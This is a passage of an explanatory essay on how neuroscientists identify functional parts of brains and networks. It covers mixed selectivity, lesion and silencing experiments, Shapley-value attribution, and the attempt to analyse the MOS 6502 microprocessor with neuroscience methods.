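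One such cell cannot specify a movement. For example, a cell with an average of 20 spikes per second, a k of 10 and a preference for upward movements, at 90 degrees, fires at 25 spikes per second whether the arm moves at 30 degrees or at 150 degrees. Georgopoulos and colleagues combined the cells by drawing an arrow for each one in its preferred direction, with a length equal to the change in its firing, and adding up the arrows. They called the sum the population vector.

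Suppose four of these cells prefer right, up, left and down, and the arm moves at 30 degrees. Their rates change by +8.7, +5, −8.7 and −5. A negative change reverses a cell's arrow, so the left and down cells add to the right and up cells. The arrows sum to 17.3 right and 10 up, which points at exactly 30 degrees. With many real, noisy cells, the population vector pointed close to the direction in which the monkey reached.

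This code is distributed, but each cell can still be described briefly. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is much harder to describe cell by cell because many of its neurons have mixed selectivity, meaning they respond to combinations of several variables.

The best-known study of these neurons is by Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013), who analysed 237 prefrontal neurons from two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw two objects in sequence and had to remember them and their order. In some blocks of trials it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first (recognition), and in others it looked at the two objects in the right order (recall). Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks made 24 conditions. One neuron responded to a particular object when it came first, more strongly during recognition than recall.

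Rigotti and colleagues kept every neuron but added noise to its recorded responses until its average firing no longer differed between recognition and recall. A decoder could still identify which task the monkey was doing. Its accuracy began at chance early in the trial and rose as the monkey had more to remember. Hu and colleagues mistakenly describe this main result as showing that task variables remained decodable after the individually selective neurons were excluded.

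A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose one neuron fires to object A during recognition and to object B during recall, and is silent otherwise. Its average rate is the same in both tasks. A second neuron fires only to object A in both tasks. Neither neuron alone reveals the task, but the two together do. If both fire or both are silent, the task is recognition, and if exactly one fires, the task is recall.

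### Why mixing is useful

The information is there, but another neuron might not be able to use it. A simple model of a receiving neuron is a linear readout, which checks whether the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. A linear readout cannot detect when exactly one of two inputs is active.

Let a and b be variables that are each 0 or 1, and let one neuron respond to a and another to b. Whatever the weights, the readout's total for (a = 1, b = 0) plus its total for (a = 0, b = 1) equals its total for (0, 0) plus its total for (1, 1). If the first two totals are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be as well, so the readout can't respond only when a and b differ. Adding a neuron that responds to a + b does not help, because it mixes the variables only by adding them, which the readout could already do.

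A neuron that responds to a times b solves the problem, because the readout can now give its inputs weights of 1, 1 and −2:

| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is 1 when exactly one of the variables is 1. In this example, the third neuron could compute something other than ab, as long as its response is not just a weighted sum of a and b plus a constant. Such a response is called nonlinear mixed selectivity, and it allows a population of varied and rather haphazard mixtures to be useful to the neurons that receive its signals.

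To measure this benefit, Rigotti and colleagues counted how many ways of sorting the 24 conditions into two groups a linear readout could learn. There are 2²⁴ ways, or about 17 million. The recorded neurons, supplemented with artificial ones that had the same statistics, supported nearly all of them. A simulated population in which each neuron responded to one variable supported fewer than 256. When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the number fell sharply, although a decoder could still identify both objects. The fall came from the nonlinear part of the mixing. This suggests the monkeys needed the mixtures to respond correctly, but a correlation with errors can't prove it.

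Mice seem to use the same kind of code. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons for flexible navigation decisions* reports an experiment in which mice had to combine a remembered cue with one in front of them by the "exactly one" rule to find a reward. Some neurons in the back half of the cortex fired for just one combination of the two cues, and a fairly small number of these neurons was enough to indicate the right direction accurately. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixing also makes a code more resistant to noise, even when no readout needs the combinations.

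Researchers disagree about how common such mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only a limited amount in either area. Training may also affect how much occurs. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, researchers recorded 376 neurons while two monkeys learned an "exactly one" rule for colour and shape. The variety of combinations in the activity decreased with learning.

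### Dividing a population into directions

Mixed selectivity is evidence that a single neuron can be the wrong part to look for, but the population may still divide into parts in another way. Suppose one neuron's firing rate is a + b and another's is a − b + 1, so both neurons respond to both variables. The sum of the two rates is 2a + 1, which depends only on a, and the first rate minus the second is 2b − 1, which depends only on b.

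If a researcher plots one neuron's firing rate against the other's, each moment of activity is a point on the graph. A change in the variable *a* moves the point along one diagonal, and a change in *b* moves it along the other. With 100 neurons the graph has 100 dimensions, and a variable may correspond to one direction or to a subspace, a flat region spanned by several directions. A researcher can then study each subspace largely on its own, just as Simon's heat equations separate into patterns spread over all four cubicles.

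There are infinitely many ways to choose directions, and a statistical method will always return some, so a division deserves more confidence if it also works in cases that weren't used to find it. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action in the primate prefrontal cortex*, for example, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. The researchers found a subspace that carried the decision whatever the numbers were, and it still separated "same" from "different" for new pairs. Stronger evidence would come from pushing the activity along one direction and seeing only the matching variable change in the animal's behaviour, while an equally strong push in another direction leaves that variable alone. This is far easier to do in an artificial network than in a brain.

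### Shared motifs in trained networks

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo looked for parts of this kind in artificial recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another so that activity continues from moment to moment. They trained each network to do 15 tasks that neuroscientists often give to animals. In one task, the network receives a direction, waits, and then responds in the same direction. In the "anti" version, it responds in the opposite direction. A separate input specifies which task to do.

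To understand a trained network, Driscoll and colleagues looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that don't change while the input stays the same. In the memory tasks, they found an approximate ring of fixed points, with each position representing a direction. The network stores a direction by settling near the corresponding position. During the delay, the ring lies in a subspace where activity doesn't affect the output, so the network can hold the direction without responding. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into a subspace where activity drives the output.

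The same ring serves several tasks. Driscoll and colleagues changed the input from one task to another in 20 small steps and tracked the fixed points. Between the ordinary and "anti" memory tasks, the ring was present at every step, which suggests that both tasks use it. For two tasks with little in common, the relevant fixed point jumped elsewhere. They call each reusable piece a dynamical motif, a pattern of change over time that carries out a particular computation.

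Two further tests support this division. In one, they set the activity of the cluster of units for delayed responses to zero, which harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. The network still took in the direction normally, but the ring mostly failed to rotate into the output directions. In the other, they trained a network on two tasks that together contained the motifs needed for the "anti" memory task, then froze everything except the weights for that task's input. The network learned the task about as well as one that had practised all 14 others. Networks that had never learned the "anti" motif learned it much more slowly or failed.

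A motif is therefore a part that researchers can identify and remove, and that the network reuses, though it is neither a single unit nor the whole network. But the tasks shared steps by design, which probably encouraged the network to reuse motifs across them. The boundaries between clusters were also partly arbitrary, and Driscoll and colleagues sometimes had to remove two neighbouring clusters together.

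The match between motifs and particular units depended on a small detail, whether the units' activity could be negative. When activity could only be positive, each motif tended to occupy its own cluster of units. When it could also be negative, similar motifs were spread across the units, and a search for specialised units would have missed them.

### Why neurons that cannot fire below zero may be easier to interpret

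Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that the same detail matters in brains. A population of neurons can usually represent the same variables along many different sets of directions, and the neurons that receive its output can adjust their weights to match. The code therefore has a symmetry, since rotating it changes what every neuron responds to but leaves the computation the same. Whittington and Dorrell think this symmetry breaks because a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero spikes and because spikes use energy.

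Suppose two neurons represent two independent variables, x and y, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. If each neuron follows one variable, it needs a baseline of 1 to keep its firing rate from going below zero. If the code is rotated so that one neuron follows 0.8x − 0.6y and the other follows 0.6x + 0.8y, each signal can fall to −1.4, so each neuron needs a baseline of 1.4. If energy use is the average squared firing rate, the two mixed neurons use about 4.6 in total and the two pure ones about 2.7. Without the limit at zero, neither pair would need a baseline and both would use about 0.67, so there would be no reason to prefer either.

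Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. They assume that the variables are independent, that each neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of them plus a baseline, and that the population keeps a fixed amount of variation. Without the last assumption, neurons would use the least energy by not firing at all. Under all three assumptions, every neuron in the most energy-efficient code responds to at most one variable.

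Real variables are seldom independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that whether neurons mix variables depends mainly on which extreme values occur together. If x and y sometimes reach −1 at once, a neuron that follows x + y needs a baseline of 2. In the simplest case, the energy comparison depends on the squares of the baselines, which gives 4 for this neuron and 1 + 1 = 2 for two neurons that each follow one variable. But if x and y are never very low together, and their sum never falls below −1.3, the figure for the mixed neuron is only 1.69, so mixing uses less energy.

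The theory therefore predicts that two correlated variables will still have separate neurons if all their extreme combinations occur, and that neurons will mix them if enough of those combinations are missing. Dorrell and colleagues found this pattern in several kinds of artificial network. In the simplest kind, removing one critical data point switched the best code from pure to mixed.

They also use the theory to explain why two experiments on grid cells got different results. Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of a set of places arranged in a hexagonal pattern. In one 2019 experiment, the pattern warped towards the places where rats found rewards. In another, it rotated but continued to represent only location. They attribute the difference to how the rewards were placed. In the first experiment, the rewards stayed in fixed places all day, so many combinations of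 location and reward never occurred. In the second, the animals spent part of their time looking for rewards scattered at random. The explanation fits both results, but it came after them. A better test would be to remove particular combinations of location and reward from an animal's environment and check whether its neurons begin to respond to both.

If the theory is right, some reports of mixed selectivity may be mistaken. Dorrell and colleagues trained a network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit represented only one object. When they analysed the units as if they knew about only two of the objects, the units for the third appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two.

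Whittington and Dorrell also argue that a researcher could tell which method a network uses by looking at its neurons one at a time. They describe an "exactly one" task with a third input that indicates the answer by either a wide or a narrow margin. When the margin is wide, a trained network relies on the third input and represents the four cases with two neurons. When it is narrow, the network uses a separate neuron for each case.

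The proof does not extend to every kind of code. Whittington and colleagues have since corrected their paper to include a counterexample in which neurons work in pairs, one firing when a quantity is positive and the other when it is negative, so neither needs a baseline. The quantities are mixtures of x and y, so all four neurons are mixed, yet the code uses half the energy of the best code the theorem allows. Pairs that followed x and y separately would use exactly the same energy, so pure neurons no longer have an energy advantage. This is a serious limitation, because the retina uses paired cells of roughly this kind, one type for light and one for dark.

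The theory also works best when other neurons need only the variables themselves. If they need nonlinear combinations, as in the "exactly one" task, mixing may be the better arrangement. Dorrell and colleagues also assume that there are more neurons than variables, which would not hold in language models with superposition. Whittington and Dorrell call their broader thesis "a long way from substantiated". Most of their examples come from the prefrontal cortex and from the hippocampus and nearby areas. They accept that vision is a harder case, because researchers do not know what method the brain uses there and often cannot say exactly what the task is.

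## What does removing or silencing a part reveal?

To find out whether an animal depends on a part of its brain, researchers have to interfere with that part. The oldest method is to destroy it. Newer methods can silence it for an hour or two with a drug, or for a fraction of a second with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically altered neurons.

### The logic of lesions

If an animal loses a behaviour after a lesion, and the surgery did no other harm, the behaviour depended in some way on the missing part. But the researcher can't tell from the loss alone what the part did. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who examines a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. The ones that can't display video properly all have damaged video cards. She correctly concludes that the card is necessary for the display, but she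 hasn't learned anything about how it works.

A lesion may also disrupt one task and spare another only because the first task is harder. A sceptic could say, for example, that people with severe damage to the language network can still do sums only because sums need less of the brain to be working. To answer this kind of objection, neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task X and spares task Y, and a lesion elsewhere impairs Y and spares X. In this case, they would need a person who speaks normally but can no longer do sums. Difficulty alone can't explain both patterns, since each task would have to be harder than the other.

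Researchers usually conclude from a double dissociation that the two parts contribute independently to the two tasks. Even if they are right, they have learned little about what each part does. Cutting the power lead to a computer's screen removes the picture and leaves the sound, and cutting the lead to its speakers does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, but neither lead processes pictures or sound. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) add in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* that a double dissociation relies on removing one part at a time, which can mislead researchers even about whether a part matters.

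### When either part is enough

In primates, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain can each trigger quick eye movements called saccades. Each has its own connection to the brainstem circuits that prepare the movement. According to *Methods matter*, permanently losing either structure causes only temporary trouble making saccades, but losing both causes lasting trouble.

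The simplest version of this problem has two parts, A and B, and a behaviour scored 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. The table compares a system in which either part is enough with one that needs both.

| Parts left intact | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who removes one part at a time never sees the bottom row. If either part is enough, neither removal changes anything, and the researcher wrongly concludes that both parts are irrelevant. If both are needed, each removal causes a loss of 1, so the losses add up to 2 even though the total was only 1. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) describes the same double counting in artificial networks, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) reports that redundancy is very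 common in them.

The remedy is to measure every combination and average the results. In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide what a group earns among its members, and Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, applied it to lesions. Imagine starting with every part removed and restoring the parts one by one. The Shapley value of part i is the average improvement when it returns, taken over every possible order:

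φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, S is the set of parts restored before part i, v is the performance with those parts intact, and the sum runs over all n! orders.

Two parts, A and B, can be restored in two orders. If either part alone is enough for the full score of 1, whichever is restored first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Averaging over both orders gives each part a Shapley value of (1 + 0)/2 = ½, and the two values add up to the full score.

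If both parts are needed, whichever returns second adds 1, so each part again gets ½. The Shapley value corrects the errors of single lesions, but it is the same for substitutes as for partners. To distinguish them, the researcher can subtract the scores with A alone and B alone from the score with both. The result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the substitutes and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the partners.

The number of experiments needed grows very quickly, because n parts have 2ⁿ combinations of intact and missing parts. Ten parts have 1,024 combinations, 20 have about a million, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Researchers therefore measure a sample and estimate the rest. In *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) studied eight pairs of neurons that a worm uses to find chemicals. They had results for 31 of the 256 combinations and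 used a statistical model to predict the others. One pair, called ASE, contributed most to finding every chemical they analysed. Another pair, ASH, had a negative contribution, meaning that on average a worm did better without it. This is consistent with other experiments showing that ASH helps worms avoid toxic chemicals.

Ablation can produce odd results even in a very small network. Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved an artificial network of 19 units that played the arcade game Space Invaders, though not very well, and ablated its units and connections. Removing one unit's connection to itself did more damage than any other single ablation, but removing that whole unit, along with all 11 of its connections, had almost no effect.

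The unit made the player do nothing, and its connection to itself limited its activity. Without that connection, a signal from another unit overactivated it, and the player froze. Removing the incoming signal as well restored the score. When a second lesion undoes the harm of the first, neurologists call it the Sprague effect, which they first described in cats. The Shapley values helped identify the right connections, but Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that such values do not show what a part computes. They learned what the units computed by following their activity during the game.

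### Sudden silencing and lasting damage

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found that briefly silencing a part can make it look more important than it is. This can happen even though the brain has no time to adapt, which might seem to make brief silencing a cleaner test than destroying the part.

Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Earlier work had shown that rats could still do this when tested 5 to 10 days after losing their motor cortex. But when the researchers injected a tiny amount of muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats, the rats performed badly. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days after the surgery it performed as well as ever.

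They found the same contrast in zebra finches. A male finch learns one song and repeats it almost unchanged throughout his adult life. The song's timing seems to come from a region called HVC, which receives excitatory signals from another region, Nif. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds. These birds began to sing again two days later, and their songs were much as before. Five other birds received muscimol in Nif and sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into something like a young bird's babbling. Birds that have lost HVC sing in a similar way.

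To see what happened in the two days after a lesion, the researchers recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side. In the four birds with large enough lesions, activity in HVC dropped at once, and some of the songs were badly degraded. The songs returned to normal by the second day, and the pattern of HVC activity during singing did so by the third.

Otchy and colleagues explain this with a model in which HVC is a chain of neurons, each group triggering the next. For example, a neuron in the chain might need an input of 10 to fire, and get 8 from the previous group and 4 from Nif. If Nif goes silent, the input falls to 8 and the chain breaks there. Over the next hours or days, the neuron adjusts to its lack of activity by lowering its threshold, perhaps to 7, and the chain works again. In this model, the chain holds the order of the song, and Nif only helps to keep the neurons near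 their threshold. The model predicts that songs will at first run slowly and often stop early, and the birds' songs did both. The researchers could not rule out other explanations for the recovery.

They call a part permissive if a behaviour needs its activity at that moment but gets no essential information from it, and instructive if it supplies information or a computation that the system can't get elsewhere. By this definition, Nif is permissive for singing a song that the bird already knows. It may well be instructive for other tasks, such as learning the song from a tutor. Similarly, a rat needs its motor cortex to learn the lever task, but not to perform it afterwards. A more recent experiment also suggests that Nif does not direct the song from moment to moment. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, brief pulses of light on Nif's fibres in HVC caused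 no measurable change in the songs of four birds.

### Recovery after damage

Lasting lesions have the opposite weakness, because they can make a part look less important than it was. If an animal recovers, it may never have needed the part for that behaviour, but *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that another area may have taken over. Animals can relearn a skill with practice, and a rat that has lost one way of doing a task may find another.

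Otchy and colleagues chose their two behaviours with this in mind. A rat can't practise the lever task without a lever, and the finches with lesions on both sides did not sing until their songs had recovered. Each rat's movements and each bird's song also returned to their old form, which would be surprising if the animals had found a new method.

Slow recovery is harder to interpret. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC of adult finches. The birds sang badly for 30 to 90 days and then recovered songs very similar to their originals, but some of the activity in HVC remained abnormal. The circuit was probably producing the song in a different way, so the recovery doesn't show that the muted neurons had no role in the original song.

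### Two halves of a motor plan

Redundancy and compensation can also be hard to tell apart within a single trial. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports that silencing either of two movement areas in mice often had less effect than silencing both. The two areas may do the same job, or other areas may quickly compensate when one is silenced.

In 2016 Nuo Li, Karel Svoboda, Shaul Druckmann and colleagues took a similar problem further by studying the anterior lateral motor cortex, a region at the front of the mouse cortex with a left and a right half. In the type of task they used, a mouse learns whether to lick left or right, waits a second or two, and then licks. During the wait, the activity of neurons in both halves shows which way the mouse will lick.

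Janelia Research Campus' *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016) describes how the team briefly silenced one half during the wait. When the neurons became active again, they caught up to where they would have been without the interruption, and the mouse usually licked the correct way. Existing models had predicted that the neurons would resume where they had left off.

Four simple accounts of where the plan is stored make different predictions about which halves will hold the plan after the silencing ends:

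| Where the plan is stored | One half silenced | Both halves silenced | Halves disconnected, one silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| In each half, with no exchange | Only the other half | Neither | Only the other half |
| Jointly, so each half needs the other | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| In a third region that feeds both | Both | Both | Both |
| In each half, and each can restore the other | Both | Neither | Only the other half |

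Li and colleagues did all three experiments, and the results matched the last row. When they silenced both halves, the activity recovered poorly and the mice often licked the wrong way. When they disconnected the halves and silenced one, that half did not recover, although the other was undisturbed. The plan is therefore stored in two modules, meaning parts that can each do the job largely alone, and the connection between them lets one correct the other. A researcher who had only silenced one half and checked where the mouse licked might have concluded that neither half mattered much.

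The experiments reveal less about what happens inside each half. Druckmann said that once the team rewrote the older models to include two connected modules, all of them worked, so the data could not show which was right. The system also extends beyond the two halves. *Activity map of a cortico-cerebellar loop underlying motor planning* reports that briefly disturbing certain parts of the cerebellum also wipes out the plan. The cerebellum may store part of the plan, or it may supply activity that the cortex needs to maintain it. Otchy and colleagues found the same ambiguity with Nif.

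The organisation also varies between animals. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both halves at once while silencing one. In some mice, each half kept the plan while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left half erased the plan from the right, but silencing the right half hardly affected the left. Mice recovered better when the undisturbed half kept more of the plan.

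Training seems to cause some of this difference. The mice felt an object with their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left half of the brain. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice to use their left whiskers, the right half tended to lead instead. Silencing one half lowered the mice's accuracy only from about 84% to 77% on average, but that average covers two quite different arrangements.

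### From causal relevance to causal role

Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a part is causally relevant (changing it changes the behaviour) and identifying its causal role (what it does). They recommend that researchers first state the operation they think a part performs, then predict what an intervention should change, when the change should occur, and what should stay the same.

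Removing one part at a time can show that it matters, but this misses parts whose work another part can take over. Removing parts together reveals those substitutes. Comparing sudden with lasting removal, while recording from downstream regions and preventing practice, helps distinguish instructive parts from permissive ones. Cutting the connection between two parts tests whether one restores the other. None of these designs identifies what operation is being performed unless rival accounts of it predict different results, as the four accounts of the motor plan did.

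It often helps to alter a part's activity instead of stopping it. If HVC sets the timing of a finch's song, then slowing HVC down should stretch the song without changing its sounds. Michael Long and Michale Fee tested this in 2008 by cooling HVC by a few degrees. The songs slowed by up to 45%, and their sounds changed only slightly. Cooling RA, the next region on the route to the muscles, did not affect the timing.

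## Could the methods of neuroscience explain a computer chip?

It is hard to check whether a method for studying brains works, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. One way to check is to try the method on a machine that people built and already understand. The idea began as a joke about a radio, and in 2017 two researchers tried it on a real processor.

### A radio and a desktop computer

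In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Yuri Lazebnik (2002) started from a puzzle in his own field, the study of how cells kill themselves. Biologists were publishing about 10,000 papers a year on the subject, yet the more facts they collected, the less they seemed to understand. A teacher had once advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he imagined biologists trying to repair a broken radio with about a hundred components, knowing only that it was supposed to play music.

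Lazebnik's biologists buy a large supply of identical radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One laboratory finds that the music stops without a long metal object, and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds that the radio can play without the metal object but needs a graphite one. They argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two is needed. The objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands. Both laboratories reported their results correctly, but each result held for only one position of the switch.

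The biologists can sometimes repair a radio, for example by replacing a part that has visibly burned. They can't repair it if an adjustable part is on the wrong setting, because the setting doesn't show in the part's appearance or its connections. Lazebnik thinks a repairman would succeed because engineers have a better language. A circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives the key values of each component, so an engineer can calculate what the circuit will do and recognise familiar modules such as an amplifier.

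Brown applied the idea to neuroscience in the 2014 tale that includes the computers damaged by hammer blows. Other researchers in the tale use a heat-detecting camera and find that opening a file involves a network of the disk, its controller, the memory and the processor. They even learn to diagnose broken disk controllers by comparing 25 computers that have the fault with 25 working ones, but they still can't say how a computer opens a file.

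Another researcher pushes an electrode into the part of the processor that does arithmetic. He finds a spot that responds to some numbers more than others and concludes that the area represents numbers. The spot actually carries a single binary digit. In binary notation, the digit for fours is 1 for the numbers 4 to 7 and 12 to 15, and 0 for 8 to 11. A wire carrying that digit would look like a neuron that responds to a strange set of numbers, and the researcher would have no reason to suspect binary notation unless he already had it in mind. Brown concludes that neuroscientists need a shared theory of how small elements form functional units, comparable to circuit theory in engineering.

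### What an explanation of the chip looks like

Lazebnik and Brown imagined their results, but Jonas and Kording (2017) obtained real ones in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by studying a processor as if it were an animal. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the circular problem they wanted to escape. Researchers can't tell whether their methods of analysis are useful until they have the data, or whether the data are useful until they have tested the methods.

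Their processor was the MOS 6502, which ran early Apple computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. According to Archaeology Magazine, eight engineers left Motorola in 1974 and finished the chip within a year. Decades later, the Visual6502 team dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid and photographed its surface through a microscope. As *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* describes, they turned the images into a list of 3,510 transistors and their connections. Their simulation of the processor and the console's graphics chip ran real Atari games.

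Jonas and Kording used a simulation of this kind, so they could record every transistor without noise and repeat any experiment exactly. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

They also set out in advance what a satisfying explanation would look like. The processor reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts on or off. These parts include registers, which each store one byte (eight binary digits, or bits), and the arithmetic logic unit, which adds and subtracts. The result goes back to a register or to memory, and the processor reads the next instruction.

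Each part of the chip has its own explanation. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for whole bytes, which is mostly a row of one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder takes one bit from each number and a carry from the adder to its right, then produces one bit of the answer and a new carry. To add 3 and 1, which are 011 and 001 in binary, the rightmost adder computes 1 + 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. The next computes 1 + 0 plus the carry, outputs 0 and carries 1. The third computes 0 + 0 plus the carry and outputs 1, so the answer is 100, or 4.

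A one-bit adder consists of logic gates, and a gate consists of a few transistors. A NAND gate, for example, outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. Its output wire is normally at a high voltage, which stands for 1. Two transistors in a row connect the wire to ground, and each input switches on one of them when it is 1. The voltage drops to 0 only when both transistors are on.

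An engineer who knows all this can explain how each part's output depends on its inputs, and how the parts at one level make up the parts at the next. Most of that explanation doesn't involve individual transistors. Jonas and Kording compare this to how many neuroscientists study the hippocampus as a region rather than cell by cell.

### Wiring and lesions

In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), Jonas and Kording had already tried out a program that sorts cells into types by their connections and positions. They applied it to the area of the 6502 that contains three registers. One type it found consisted of transistors that store bits. Two others mostly inverted signals, turning 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with the rest of the chip.

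They presented this as a success in 2014, but three years later they called it only "superficially impressive". Both descriptions seem fair. The groups are real, but Jonas and Kording needed the circuit diagrams to identify them. Sorting transistors into types also doesn't show which ones together hold a byte, or what makes the byte change.

They then tested every transistor for its effect on the games, counting a game as broken if the chip failed to draw its first frame. Of the transistors, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped just one. (These figures add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.) The transistors that stopped just one game belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders and aren't specialised for any game, though a naive researcher might conclude from these results that some are specific to Donkey Kong.

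The way they made the lesions helps to explain the result. Jonas and Kording didn't remove transistors but forced them on, one at a time. Here is what that does to a NAND gate with inputs a and b:

| a | b | Normal output | Output with a's transistor stuck on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The damaged gate gives the wrong output only when a is 0 and b is 1. If this combination comes up at an important moment while Donkey Kong is loading, but not while the other games are, the transistor will look specific to Donkey Kong. If it never comes up before the first frame, the transistor will look useless. So the 1,565 transistors whose damage had no effect are not necessarily useless, and some of them might well have been necessary for a fourth game.

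### Recording the chip's activity

Transistors switch on and off in bursts that look rather like a neuron's spikes. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and compared each transistor's firing rate during Space Invaders with the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording show five of them, and know from the chip's design that none is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness.

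They suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. If a game shows a dark screen while it sets up its memory and a bright one afterwards, any transistor that is more active during the set-up will appear tuned to dark pixels. The mouse recordings had a similar problem, because a region that reflects only the animal's choice can seem to carry information about what the animal sees.

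They next looked at whether transistors fired together. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that each one acts independently. But a model that treated them as independent failed badly at predicting how many would fire at the same moment. These two results can both be true because small correlations add up. If each of N transistors has variance v and the average correlation between pairs is ρ, the variance of their total activity is

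N × v × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

With 64 transistors and an average correlation of 0.02, the variance of their total activity is about 2.3 times what it would be if the transistors were independent. In 2006, researchers reported the same combination of weakly correlated pairs and strongly coordinated groups in neurons. Simple switches can also produce this pattern, so finding it reveals little about what a circuit computes.

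Brain scanners and many electrodes measure the average activity of a whole area. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging the switching of nearby transistors while the chip ran Donkey Kong. The averages looked like brain signals, with rhythms that differed between regions and a similar spread of slow and fast fluctuations. Some neuroscientists think brain rhythms help regions communicate, but Jonas and Kording know that the chip's rhythms are by-products. For example, if a program repeats a loop every thousand steps, the regions it uses will show a rhythm of that length. Making the loop longer would change the rhythm without changing how the adder works.

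Jonas and Kording then used these averages to study how regions influence one another, with a method called Granger causality. To test whether region X influences region Y, a researcher predicts Y's activity from its own past, then adds X's past and checks whether the prediction improves. A common measure of the improvement is

F = ln(error variance without X ÷ error variance with X)

If adding X's past cuts the variance of the errors from 4 to 2, F is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it doesn't reduce the variance, F is 0. Jonas and Kording used a version that also accounts for the activity of the other recorded regions.

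The analysis correctly showed the decoder influencing the bits that record the processor's status, and the registers influencing the accumulator, which is the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong it also showed two parts of the decoder communicating, when they work independently. In Pitfall it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

A false arrow can appear when something outside the recorded regions drives both. If the same signal reaches X one step before Y, X's past activity will predict Y's even though X has no effect on Y. The analysis can also miss a real connection if the program seldom uses it during the recording. Jonas and Kording also took each recording from a part of the chip whose function they already knew. A neuroscientist unsure of the boundaries between parts would probably do worse.

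Finally, they recorded all 3,510 transistors together and looked for a few patterns that could account for most of the activity. Their method, non-negative matrix factorisation, describes each transistor's activity as a weighted sum of a small number of shared signals, with no negative values allowed. They chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared each with 25 signals known from the chip's design. Two matched the two phases of the clock that synchronises the processor. Another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading from memory and writing to it.

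This was the most successful of the analyses, since it recovered real variables from the activity alone, but Jonas and Kording could name those variables only because they had a list to compare them with. Knowing the clock and read-write signals also explains very little about how the chip adds two numbers or follows an instruction. The method relies on weighted sums, and much of the chip's logic doesn't work that way. For example, when a one-bit adder receives no carry, its sum bit is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise, and no weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce that rule.

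### Was it a fair test?

Neuroscientists disagreed about the study from the start. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some who heard Jonas present it at a workshop said they'd had the same idea ten years earlier, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, said the study expressed something most thoughtful people in the field already believed.

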